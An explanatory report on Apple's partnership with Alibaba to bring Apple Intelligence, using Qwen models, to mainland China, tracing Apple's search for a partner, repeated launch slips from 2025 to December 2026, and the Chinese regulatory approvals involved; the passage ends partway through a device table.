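# Alibaba's difficult path as Apple's AI partner in China, 2025–2026

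## Why did Apple need a Chinese AI partner, and why did it choose Alibaba?

Apple Intelligence is Apple's set of AI features for the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro headset. Apple first released it in the United States in October 2024, but did not offer it on iPhones sold in mainland China, where the authorities had yet to approve any foreign AI model. In February 2025 the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba emerged as Apple's main partner for a Chinese version, which would use Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models. The launch was planned for about May 2025 but did not happen that year. Xinhua's *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) reports the dates Alibaba later announced, 4 November 2026 for a developer test version and December for the public release in iOS 27.3.

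### Apple Intelligence and Qwen

Apple Intelligence is a set of features spread across the phone. In the version Apple (2024) described at launch, Writing Tools can rewrite, proofread or summarise text in almost any app. Other features condense emails and notifications, transcribe phone calls, find a photograph from a description and remove a stranger from the background. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, better understands users who stumble over a sentence, and it keeps the context from one request to the next. The features are built mainly on Apple's own models, many of which run on the phone. Requests that need more computing power go to Apple's servers through Private Cloud Compute, which Apple says stores none of the user's data.

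Apple uses ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, for a narrower purpose. Apple added it in a software update on 11 December 2024, together with visual intelligence, which lets people look up objects and places through the phone's camera (Apple, 2024). Users who turn on the ChatGPT link can have Siri, Writing Tools or visual intelligence pass it a question, such as one about a document or a picture. They do not need an OpenAI account, and if they don't have one, Apple hides their IP address and OpenAI agrees not to store the request.

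For a Chinese version, Apple therefore needed both a substitute for ChatGPT and a way to get the underlying models, whether its own or another company's, approved by the Chinese regulator. News reports from 2024 and early 2025 seldom specify which of these needs a prospective partner was meant to meet, so some of the reports are hard to compare.

Alibaba introduced Qwen in April 2023 as Tongyi Qianwen, a few months after ChatGPT set off a race among Chinese technology companies. The name Qwen now covers both the models and the assistant that runs on them. Alibaba soon began publishing the models' weights, the learned numbers that let outside developers run and adapt a model on their own machines. According to Lucia (2026) in *Apple’s China AI partner has had a rough ride*, some teams inside Alibaba kept using Meta's rival model, Llama, well into 2024, and Qwen2.5 began to win over developers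 in China and the United States only late that year. Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, counted more than 2 billion Qwen downloads in the first seven months of 2026, far more than for Google's or Meta's models.

### Why ChatGPT could not do the job in China

China has long blocked ChatGPT, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes, and OpenAI does not officially offer its products in mainland China or Hong Kong. People there used virtual private networks to reach the chatbot, Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* in June 2024, while developers used proxies and overseas servers. On 9 July 2024, a month after Apple first showed Apple Intelligence to the public, OpenAI began blocking those developers.

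Chinese law requires any company that wants to offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China to register it first with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, which publishes a list of the services it has accepted. According to a Library of Congress (2023) summary, an early draft of the rules would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch, but the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The rules define a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to provide generative AI services, which seems broad enough to include a phone maker as well as the company that trained the model.

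Chinese regulators vet each AI model to make sure it does not sway public opinion in ways the government dislikes, according to a June 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple looks for Chinese partner for Apple Intelligence* (2024). By March 2024 the CAC had approved 117 generative AI products, none from a foreign developer. Early that year, Apple explored getting a foreign model approved but concluded that the regulators were unlikely to agree. According to the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, this conclusion led Apple to step up its talks with Chinese companies.

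An unnamed senior CAC official made the same point to the *Financial Times* in November 2024, saying that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local firms. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Faces Complex Approval Process in China*, which summarises the interview, adds that foreign device makers could expect a "simple and straightforward approval process" if they used Chinese models that the CAC had already approved. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was in China that week for a meeting between business leaders and the premier, Li Qiang. Samik Chatterjee, an analyst at JP Morgan, thought the uncertainty could push the launch well into the second half of 2025 or later, unless Apple was flexible and took on several Chinese partners.

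The easy route the official offered was for foreign companies that put an approved Chinese model in their phones, so a local partner alone might not have been enough. Apple seems in the end to have trained its own model for China instead, with support from Alibaba. ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Turns to Alibaba to Help Build AI Model for China* (2026) summarises an August 2026 Reuters report that attributes this account to three unnamed people.

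### Baidu first

Apple had been looking for a partner for some time by then. It began testing models from leading Chinese developers in 2023, according to two people who spoke to The Information, an American technology publication (quoted in Gruber, 2025). The first public sign of the search came on 22 March 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported initial talks between Apple and Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine. The reason the *Journal* gave, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple in Talks to Use Baidu AI in Chinese iPhones, WSJ Says* (2024), was again that Chinese regulators must vet all AI models.

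Baidu was a natural first candidate. It had released its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, a month before Alibaba introduced Qwen, and by the end of that year Baidu claimed more than 100 million users for it. According to the *Journal*'s June report, Apple was still talking to several companies, including Alibaba and Baichuan, a Beijing start-up. But at some point in 2024, Apple made Baidu its primary partner, according to The Information's two sources.

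In December 2024 The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge of the project, reported that engineers from Apple and Baidu were racing to adapt Baidu's models for the iPhone, but that the models often misread prompts and gave inaccurate answers to everyday requests. In an example from the report repeated by AppleInsider, Baidu's model would answer a request for a restaurant recommendation from its training data, whereas Apple wanted an answer that suited the person asking.

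The companies also disagreed about data. Baidu wanted to keep data from iPhone users who made AI searches, according to 9to5Mac, which notes that this conflicts directly with the design of Private Cloud Compute. It would also have given Baidu more than Apple had allowed OpenAI, at least for people who use ChatGPT without an account. Mo and Goh (2024), in *Apple in talks with Tencent, ByteDance to roll out AI features*, describe the dispute as one over using iPhone users' data to train AI models. The two accounts are compatible, since a company has to keep data before it can train on it, but they do not corroborate each other because both rely on the same report in The Information. Money does not seem to have been the obstacle, since Apple was reportedly going to pay Baidu a fee for its Ernie 4.0 model and cover the cost of adapting it.

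### The other candidates

Apple widened its search again in late 2024. MacRumors, summarising the *Financial Times*, lists TikTok's owner ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot among the companies Apple approached. In December, three sources told Mo and Goh that Apple was in very early talks with ByteDance and with Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. ByteDance declined to comment, and Apple and Tencent did not immediately respond.

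Apple had good reason to hurry. It had briefly dropped out of China's top five smartphone sellers in the second quarter of 2024. In the third quarter its sales there fell 0.3% from a year earlier, while those of its Chinese rival Huawei rose 42%, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited by Mo and Goh. In November Huawei released the Mate 70 series, with AI features that run on Huawei's own model, while Apple's newest iPhones had no comparable features in China.

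DeepSeek was a late addition to Apple's list of candidates. The small Chinese company had startled the industry in January 2025 with its reasoning model R1. Apple assessed DeepSeek's models but passed despite their strength, reportedly because the team lacked the people and experience to support such a large customer. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) and Chinese state media repeat this explanation, but it comes from one unnamed person in The Information's report. It is still plausible, because putting a model into tens of millions of phones takes years of engineering support and dealings with regulators, and benchmark scores don't show whether a supplier can manage that.

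Reports barely explain why Apple passed over the other candidates. Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*, which carries Reuters' summary of The Information's report, names Tencent and ByteDance among the companies whose models Apple considered, but gives no reason why it chose neither. The coverage stops mentioning Baichuan and Moonshot without explanation.

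### The Alibaba deal becomes public

The Information broke the news of the Alibaba partnership on 11 February 2025. One person with direct knowledge of the decision said that Apple had recently begun working with Alibaba on AI features for China, and that the two companies had already submitted jointly developed features to the CAC for approval. Apple and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, and Baidu did not respond to questions from Lim. On 12 February, Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong rose by almost 8.5%, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3% before recovering.

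Other newsrooms soon found their own sources. Caixin's *Apple, Alibaba Join Forces to Bring AI to iPhones in China* (2025) cites three people who confirmed that the companies were working together but could not say whether Apple would work only with Alibaba. Caixin's independent sourcing makes its article better evidence than the many that only repeated The Information's report.

Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, then publicly confirmed the partnership. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai on 13 February, he said that Apple had talked to a number of Chinese companies. "In the end they chose to do business with us," he said, adding, "They want to use our AI to power their phones" (Reuters, *Chinese iPhones*). Fan (2025), in *Alibaba teams up with Apple to roll out AI features for iPhones*, also reports Tsai's remark that Apple required a local partner to provide AI services in China. heise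 online's *Apple Intelligence in China* called Tsai's confirmation unusual because Apple had still not commented publicly on its plans for AI in China.

Tsai did not explain why Apple preferred Alibaba, and the reported reasons all come from anonymous sources. In *Alibaba pairs with Apple to develop AI features for China iPhones*, Zhou cites people close to the deal who attribute the choice to Qwen's strength and "cutting edge" capabilities. Such people tend to speak favorably of a deal, and Alibaba owns Zhou's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, as the article discloses. Still, the claim fits the timing, because Qwen2.5 was gaining popularity with developers while Apple was looking for a replacement for Baidu.

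The Information reported that Apple chose Alibaba partly for its vast store of data on people's shopping and payments, according to Business Recorder's summary. That data could help train models and tailor services to each user. Apple had just fallen out with Baidu over a different kind of data. Baidu reportedly wanted to keep what iPhone users typed into Apple's features, whereas Alibaba would bring data it had already collected from its own customers. Neither Apple nor Alibaba has said that Apple has used this data. Alibaba said in its October 2026 announcement that it will not train models on users' requests or the answers they receive.

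A third reason was probably Alibaba's size and its experience with large cloud customers. No source states this outright, but DeepSeek's rejection suggests it, if Apple turned down a strong model because the company behind it was too small.

### Who was to do what

In the arrangement first reported, Alibaba was Apple's main partner and Baidu had a smaller role, mostly in search. TechNode (2025), following The Information, reported on 14 February that Baidu was still developing AI-based text and image search for Apple and helping to improve Siri in Chinese. Apple's agreements with its Chinese suppliers were not exclusive, which the sources presented as a way to limit risk. According to heise online, Bloomberg also described Baidu as a second partner that would contribute some functions.

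None of the companies confirmed that division at the time. The only on-record account was Tsai's statement in Dubai that Apple needed a local partner, had talked to several companies, had chosen Alibaba, and wanted Alibaba's AI on its phones in China. The accounts of the years of testing, Baidu's selection and failures, the verdict on DeepSeek, the submission to the CAC and Baidu's remaining work all come from unnamed sources, and The Information alone reported many of them. Chelsey Lam, an analyst at Morningstar, told Zhou that the commercial terms were unknown. Tsai also did not say how much of Apple Intelligence would run on Alibaba's models. His phrase "power their phones" suggests a bigger role than ChatGPT has elsewhere, but if Reuters' sources of August 2026 are right, Apple later trained its own model for the Chinese market and paired it with Qwen and with technology from Baidu.

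The partnership faced three problems between Tsai's announcement and a working product. Approval took far longer than the CAC official's remark had suggested. The regulator registered Apple Intelligence only in July 2026, about seventeen months after the companies had reportedly submitted their features. The partnership also came under scrutiny in the United States. In early 2026, the team that builds Qwen lost several senior researchers, including its technical leader, Junyang Lin, who resigned in March.

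## How did the launch slip from May 2025 to December 2026?

Apple did not publicly name a launch date for China until 30 October 2026. The earlier dates came from the press, chiefly Bloomberg and its Apple reporter, Mark Gurman. Most were tied to a version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, rather than a particular day. Apple releases a major version every September and smaller updates in the following months, after first giving developers test versions called betas. In 2025 it began naming versions after years, so iOS 26 directly followed iOS 18.

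| Date given in | Source of the date | Expected launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bloomberg | As early as May 2025, later narrowed to iOS 18.5 | The iOS 18.5 betas lacked the features |
| May 2025 | Bloomberg | iOS 18.6, in June at the earliest | iOS 18.6 came out without them |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg | By the end of 2025, with iOS 26.1 or 26.2 | Neither update brought them to China |
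| November 2025 | Bloomberg | iOS 26.2 and 26.3 | No launch; iOS 26.3 came out in February 2026 |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg | December 2026, with iOS 27.3 | Apple confirmed the date two weeks later |
| 30–31 October 2026 | Apple and Alibaba | Developer beta on 4 November, public release in December | The beta arrived on time; the public release was still to come on 8 December |

Bloomberg always put the launch within about four months of its report. The first four forecasts failed.

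### The plan for May 2025

The May date comes from a Bloomberg report in February 2025, shortly after Joe Tsai confirmed the partnership in Dubai without saying when the features would appear. According to Engadget's *Apple could roll out AI features for iPhones in China*, Bloomberg wrote that the features could arrive "as early as May" and that Apple had set up several teams in China and the United States to work on the rollout.

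May was therefore the early end of a range. Heise online's *Apple Intelligence for China* reports that Gurman was still describing the target as "mid-year" that spring. He thought iOS 18.5 was the most likely release and said Apple had iOS 18.6 ready as a summer fallback. Apple never confirmed any of this. According to AppleInsider (2026), the company said Chinese support was coming but not when.

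Some people hoped for an even earlier launch, with iOS 18.4, because Apple said when it presented the iPhone 16e in February 2025 that Apple Intelligence would work in more languages from April. One was simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, and Tim Cook later mentioned it among the languages iOS 18.4 had added. AppleInsider's *China launch for Apple Intelligence seemingly delayed to iOS 18.6* (2025) begins by treating the announcement as a promise to launch in China in April, then points out that supporting a language is not the same as supporting a country. The update helped people who read simplified Chinese on iPhones sold elsewhere, but it did not bring Apple Intelligence to mainland iPhones. Still, the hope had some basis, since heise online mentions early traces of a Chinese version in iOS 18.4.

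By 5 May 2025 Apple had released four betas of iOS 18.5, and none of them turned on Apple Intelligence in China. Bloomberg inferred that the launch had moved to iOS 18.6. Apple made no announcement, so this inference was the first public sign of the delay. PhoneArena's *The Apple Intelligence China problem just got more complicated* gives the same account and adds that iOS 18.5 was expected in mid-May. iOS 18.6, released that summer, did not bring the features to China either. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Expansion to China Progresses With New Feedback Form* (2025) dates the delay to June and attributes it to the trade dispute between China and the United States.

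### A release for developers, misread as a launch

Also in June 2025, Alibaba released versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's free software for running AI models on the chips in its devices. Some of the press took this as a sign that the Chinese launch was close. BGR headlined its article *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*, but noted in the text that Apple had yet to offer the features to Chinese users.

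The release only made it easier for developers with Macs to run Qwen3 in their own programs. It did not change Siri or the other built-in features, and it did not amount to approval from the CAC. MLX is a tool for programmers, and anyone can convert a model with published weights to run on it. Alibaba had long published Qwen's weights, so it needed no special arrangement with Apple to do the conversion itself. At most, the release showed that Alibaba's engineers were adapting their models to Apple's chips, which they had reason to do for Mac-owning developers in any country.

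### Hopes for iOS 26

In September 2025, Bloomberg next forecast a launch before the end of the year. AppleInsider's *China may get censored Apple Intelligence by end of 2025* reports that Apple wanted the features to be a main reason people upgrade their iPhones. The launch was to come with iOS 26.1 or 26.2.

iOS 26.1 came out with more support for Chinese as a language and still no service in mainland China, much as iOS 18.4 had done. Gurman then pointed to the following two updates. He had heard that iOS 26.2 and 26.3 would bring formal support for Apple's AI services to the country, according to PhoneArena's *Next two iOS updates big news for Apple Intelligence*.

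A small piece of evidence seemed to support Gurman in late November, when a feedback form for Apple Intelligence in China appeared on Apple's website. MacRumors treated the form as progress and thought iOS 26.2 might include the features if Apple had won approval, but noted that the iOS 26.2 betas showed no sign of them and that neither Apple nor Alibaba had given a date. Apple then took the form down. It is hard to say what the form meant, because companies prepare web pages well before they need them and can publish them by mistake.

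iOS 26.2 followed in December without a Chinese launch, and iOS 26.3 in February 2026. Apple's notes for the latter mentioned only unspecified bug fixes and security updates, according to MacTrast's *Apple Releases iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3*. The notes were incomplete, since MacTrast found features that Apple had left out, such as a tool for moving data to an Android phone. Apple Intelligence in China was not among the omissions. At the end of March, China was still the last part of the world without it, as 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence rolling out now in China, per user reports* put it.

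### The accidental launch of March 2026

Early on 31 March 2026, Beijing time (still 30 March in the United States), people in mainland China began posting that they could turn on Apple Intelligence. The Siri entry in their phones' settings had changed to "Apple Intelligence and Siri", and users who turned the features on could download the model. According to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026), users reported finding live translation, visual intelligence, photo clean-up, writing tools, AI-generated emoji and Apple's image-making tool, Image Playground. On the iPhone 16 and later models, they could open visual recognition with the camera button.

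Accounts differ on which phones had the features. Technology bloggers reported them on some iPhone 15 Pro and later models running iOS 26.4, which was already public. L0vetodream, an anonymous account known for Apple leaks, said they came with the first developer beta of iOS 26.5, released the same day. Both may be right. If phones on both versions gained the features at about the same time, Apple probably used its servers to switch on software already on the phones.

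The entry soon disappeared from the settings, and people who had already downloaded the model lost access to it. Apple told the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* that a software glitch was responsible and that it had quickly fixed it. The company said it had not formally launched the service in mainland China but was working to do so, subject to regulatory approval. A support specialist gave another Chinese outlet a similar answer and had no details about the model behind the features.

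There are good reasons to believe Apple. Gurman thought Apple was unlikely to bring AI to one of its most important markets without an announcement, or in the middle of the night there. He also noticed that the system seemed to rely on Google's reverse image search, although China blocks Google's services. AppleInsider found no press release and no mention of the features on the front page of Apple's Chinese App Store. Apple also had little to gain from deliberately launching without approval, which would have annoyed the regulator it was waiting on.

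According to 9to5Mac, Gurman also reported that the features had been ready for months and lacked only approval. The accident supports much of this, since the software worked on mainland iPhones more than eight months before the planned public release. But a version that used Google's image search can't have been quite finished for Chinese users, unless Apple planned to replace that part at the last moment. It also differed from the version Apple announced in October, which leaves out Image Playground.

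It is less clear whose models people were using. In screenshots, the software answered that it was based on Baidu's ERNIE models, and L0vetodream also believed it used a Baidu model. The screenshots are weak evidence because AI models are unreliable about their own identity, and L0vetodream may have relied on similar answers. Still, nobody seems to have reported seeing Qwen.

### The Mac guide of August 2026

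The CAC registered Apple's on-device service in July 2026, which MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) described as clearance to launch. On 8 August, Reuters found a new Chinese-language guide on Apple's support site explaining how Mac users in mainland China could connect Qwen to Siri and Writing Tools. This was the first time Apple itself had told customers how to use Alibaba's AI on its devices, about eighteen months after Tsai announced the partnership.

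The guide was gone by the next day. MacRumors' *Apple Briefly Posts China Guide for Connecting Siri to Qwen AI* collects the reactions. Apple's customer service told Chinese media that it had received no notice of a new feature. Liu Dingding, a technology analyst, suggested to the state-run *Global Times* that Apple might still have technical adjustments to make as part of the regulatory process, and that the removal did not necessarily mean the plan had changed. Liu was largely right about the plan, since Apple announced the Qwen link less than three months later, but it is unknown whether technical adjustments caused the removal.

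MacRumors called the guide the clearest signal yet about when the features would reach the Mac, a reading that has held up less well. Apple published no such guide for the iPhone or iPad, but the July registration covered only the iPhone, and the plan Apple later announced puts the iPhone first and sets no date for the Mac. The guide asked for macOS 26.6 or later, a version that predates the autumn's macOS 27, so Apple may at some point have planned to have the Mac link working by the summer. It may also have posted a draft too early.

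Apple was meanwhile preparing the iPhone version. TechNode reported that code in the fifth beta of iOS 27 pointed to an edition of Apple Intelligence specifically for mainland China, but that the code did not include a launch date or the local partner's name.

### iOS 27 arrives without the features

Apple released its major annual software updates on 14 September 2026 (15 September in China). iOS 27 introduced a new generation of Apple Intelligence and Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant Apple had presented in June, though users had to join a waiting list for Siri AI. Mainland iPhones got the update without even the older Apple Intelligence features. *苹果iOS 27正式版推送！iPhone 11也能升* (2026), an article on the portal China.com (中华网), noted that Apple's release notes for the mainland version did not mention Apple Intelligence and that the launch date was still unknown.

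So the gap between Chinese iPhones and others had grown since 2025. When the first forecasts came out, Chinese users were waiting for features that Americans had had for a few months. By September 2026 they were still waiting, and Apple was already rolling out the successors to those features.

Apple received permits for recent iPhones on 29 September, and on 14 October Bloomberg reported that the launch would take place in December. TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) adds that the features would come with iOS 27.3. The December forecast was better supported than earlier ones because the registration and the permits were now both in place. Mendes (2026), in *Apple Intelligence reportedly coming to China in December, but without Siri AI*, reported that the launch would not include Siri AI.

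Cook said in Shanghai the following day that Apple Intelligence had approval for China, according to *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (于, 2026), on the website of the state-run *China Daily*. John Ternus had by then succeeded Cook as chief executive.

### The announcement and the beta

Apple finally gave its own dates in a press release on the Chinese edition of its Newsroom site. Developers would get a beta on 4 November, and the public would get the features in December with iOS 27.3. Apple said that its other platforms would follow once it had the necessary approvals. Alibaba announced the same timetable on Saturday 31 October. Reports differ on the date of Apple's release because of the time difference. MacRumors posted the news at 2:45 p.m. on Friday 30 October in California, when it was 5:45 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Intelligence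 Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, gives 30 October, and TechNode's *Apple confirms Qwen integration for China AI rollout* (2026) gives 31 October.

Apple met the first of these dates. The beta's release also fell on two calendar days, dated 3 November in MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) and 4 November in *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Developers in China who installed it on a compatible iPhone could turn the features on. Unlike in March, Apple had told them to expect this, and it did not remove the features afterwards.

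A third beta followed on 1 December, Beijing time, two weeks after the second, according to 新浪网 (Sina)'s *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). On 2 December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) still described the public launch as upcoming.

iOS 27.3 had not reached the public by 6 December. Apple sent out the release candidate, a near-final version that becomes the public one if no serious fault turns up, only in the early hours of 8 December, Beijing time. 凤凰网's *苹果iOS 27.3 RC准正式版发布！国行AI即将登场 iPhone Duo新增2D人脸解锁* (2026), also on ifeng, expected the public version the following week, which begins on 14 December. That estimate rests on Apple's usual rhythm, as Apple itself has promised nothing more exact than December.

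### How long is the delay?

If Apple keeps to December 2026, the launch will come about 19 months after May 2025, which Bloomberg gave as the earliest possible date and Apple never confirmed. The slip is 17 months if measured from July 2025, when Apple released the fallback version, iOS 18.6.

If the delay is instead counted from the US release in October 2024, Chinese users will have waited about 26 months longer than Americans. This is a better measure of what customers went without because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast, but it includes several months when nobody was predicting a Chinese launch. It also treats Apple Intelligence as a single product, although Apple released it in stages. The ChatGPT link reached American users in December 2024, so its Chinese counterpart, the Qwen extension, will arrive about 24 months later. Apple has given no date for Siri AI in China, so the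 length of that delay isn't yet known.

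## Why did the Chinese approvals take so long?

Apple needed approval from two Chinese authorities before it could offer Apple Intelligence on mainland iPhones. The CAC had to register the AI service, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks, had to update the permit for each iPhone model. The CAC registration took most of the time. Apple and Alibaba had reportedly applied by February 2025, and the CAC registered the service about seventeen months later, in July 2026. MIIT updated the permits less than three months later.

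### What the rules require

*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2023) contains China's main rules on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued these interim measures jointly with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that don't offer their systems to the public are exempt, so Apple could test a Chinese version internally without registering it. The definition of a covered service doesn't distinguish between models that run on a server and models that run on a phone.

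Article 17 requires providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment, file their algorithms with the authorities, and update the filing when something changes. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, 解 and 赵 (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, call the assessment and the filing the core requirements for generative AI products. They also describe an early case of enforcement on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect, when a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services and told the developers that they lacked the necessary permits.

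The duty to file an algorithm is older than the measures. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces it to rules on recommendation algorithms from March 2022. Rules from January 2023 on computer-generated text, speech and images extend the duty to companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, so it could cover Alibaba as well as Apple.

Providers apply through their local cyberspace office, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Officials then typically test the model, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in iClarified's *Apple AI Launch in China Delayed Amid Approval Roadblocks and Trade Tensions* (2025). The registration numbers seem to reflect the local step. Apple's begins with "Shanghai" and Qwen's with "ZheJiang", the province where Alibaba has its headquarters.

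An app that only uses a registered model goes through a different procedure. By 30 June 2025 the CAC had registered 439 generative AI services, while local offices had recorded another 233 apps or functions that connect to a registered model, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). English-language sources use "filing" and "registration" loosely, which makes the distinction hard to follow. For example, Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) first describes the city's 200 or more models as registered, then calls them filings and uses "registrations" only for its 147 AI products.

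The two procedures may explain why a CAC official could tell foreign phone makers in November 2024 that approval might be easy. Qwen was one of the first models the CAC registered, so a local record might have been enough if Apple had only connected Siri to it. But Apple also wanted to put its own model on the phone, which required a full registration.

### The applications stall

News of the delay first came in early June 2025, when two people told the *Financial Times* that the applications Apple and Alibaba had submitted earlier that year had stalled at the CAC. They blamed growing geopolitical uncertainty. One of them said that Beijing was taking longer to review deals involving American companies, particularly in sensitive fields such as AI. According to iClarified, this person also said that final clearance had to come from the State Council, China's cabinet, which was also involved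 in the trade talks with Washington. The applications could move faster once the State Council agreed. Apple, Alibaba, the CAC and the State Council did not respond to the newspaper.

Relations between the United States and China were poor. Some US tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% in April. A 90-day pause followed, but by June China was accusing the United States of seriously violating their Geneva agreement, according to Cult of Mac's *Trade tensions stall Apple Intelligence rollout in China*. The same article describes the launch as "indefinitely delayed", a stronger claim than the *Financial Times*' source made.

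A general backlog is unlikely to explain the delay, because the CAC's list of registered services doubled in nine months while Apple waited. The list grew from 346 at the end of March 2025 to 439 at the end of June. In December the agency put the number at more than 700, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). That total appears to leave out apps built on registered models, since Beijing's 200 or so models made up 30% of the national total in early January.

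Apple may have added to the wait by changing what it was applying for. While the approval was pending, it set up a company in Shanghai with US$35 million in registered capital to develop software and to store and process data, according to Deng's *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture as AI push in China still in*. This company, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), later received the registration. The registration number contains the digits 20250616, which look like the date 16 June 2025. This might be when the Shanghai office accepted the application, but it can't be the date of approval, which came more than a year later.

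If so, Apple filed the successful application about four months after the one reported in February 2025, and less than two weeks after the *Financial Times* wrote that the earlier ones were stuck. That would fit Reuters' later report that Apple trained its own model for China. But the authorities have not explained the number, and the digits may mean something else.

### Seven services on one day

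On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced on its WeChat account that it had registered seven generative AI services that run on phones. One was "Apple智能", the Chinese name of Apple Intelligence. According to 凤凰网科技's *苹果iPhone 15 Pro及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), Apple's registration is dated 8 July and covers use on Apple phones. The other six services came from Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Samsung and ZTE (listed under its Nubia brand in Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026)). 新浪网's *国行苹果AI功能完成备案,合作方包括巴巴* (2026) dates all seven registrations to 8 July, but it is a weak source because it names MIIT, not the CAC, as the regulator that published the list.

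In this list, unlike its earlier ones, the CAC explicitly labelled the services as on-device ones for phones and tied each to a single brand (李, 2026, *7款手机端侧大模型通过备案，苹果智能在列*). Caixin reports that the CAC had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones. The CAC registered three more on 23 September, from Honor, Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company StepFun (魏 and 鲁, 2026, *3款手机端侧生成式AI服务完成备案，荣耀、小米、阶跃在列*).

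The CAC did not explain the timing of its decision. In a short notice reproduced in 新京报's *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), it said only that it and other departments were registering services in an orderly way under the interim measures, to promote innovation and the proper use of generative AI. It did not mention the length of Apple's wait or relations with the United States.

Some of the coverage made the registration sound more final than it was. Tolomia (2026), in *Apple Intelligence wins China approval, with Alibaba's AI model powering the rollout*, treated the registration as also removing the regulatory obstacle to the new Siri, which Apple still can't offer in China. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* expected the features in the autumn, because launches usually come within a few months of registration. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device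 AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) more cautiously described the registration as removing one key hurdle. An industry insider quoted by 陈, 张 and colleagues (2026), in *七款手机大模型获备案 多家公司回应*, also pointed out that a registered service is not necessarily open to users.

### The phone permits

The last approval the iPhone needed was from MIIT. On 14 October 2026 the ministry published records showing that it had renewed the iPhones' network access permits on 29 September. The new permits list three registered AI models: Apple's own, Qwen, and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video model. According to 凤凰网科技, MIIT added the AI registration numbers for the iPhone 15 Pro and later, but not for the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus. The iPhone 15 Pro and later are also the iPhones that can run Apple Intelligence in other countries.

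*苹果中文AI终于要落地了* (快科技, 2026) reports that the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, received a trial permit on 2 September, and that MIIT replaced this permit on the 29th with one that listed the AI models. That change might have been part of the normal move from a trial permit to a full one. But the iPhone 15 Pro dates from 2023, so the AI models are the most likely reason for renewing its permit on the same day.

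It is unclear what MIIT checked before adding the models, or which rule required it to list them. The ministry issued detailed requirements for AI phones only on 6 November, more than five weeks after it renewed Apple's permits. The requirements apply to phones, tablets and wearables that come with AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks for the user. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), manufacturers must test whether the agent works properly with the device and assess whether criminals could use it for fraud. Each agent should have a unique identity code. If a device changes significantly after receiving its permit, the manufacturer must report this to MIIT and have the device tested as required.

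东方财富网's *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026) describes the notice as the first to bring devices with agents systematically into the network access rules. The notice therefore can't be the reason Apple had to wait for its permits in September, but it may affect what Apple releases next. If MIIT considers Siri AI an agent, Apple will probably have to meet the new requirements before offering it. 周's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that manufacturers who upgrade agents through software updates must also draw up a plan and submit it to experts for review, which would then apply if Apple sent Siri AI to existing phones this way.

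According to an October article on ChinaTechNews.com, Apple will also need the Chinese government's approval to update the AI models after the first release. Outside China, Apple can update a model whenever it is ready, so the Chinese version could fall behind again if these reviews are slow.

### What the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro still lack

TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the CAC published its list in July, Alibaba said Qwen would become part of Apple Intelligence on the iPad, Mac and Vision Pro as well as the iPhone. Alibaba was describing the companies' plans; the registration covers only phones. Apple has said that its other devices must wait for the necessary approvals, which it has not listed.

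| Device | CAC registration of Apple's service | MIIT permit listing the AI models |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro and later | 8 July 2026 | 29 September 2026 |
| iPad | Not yet | None reported |
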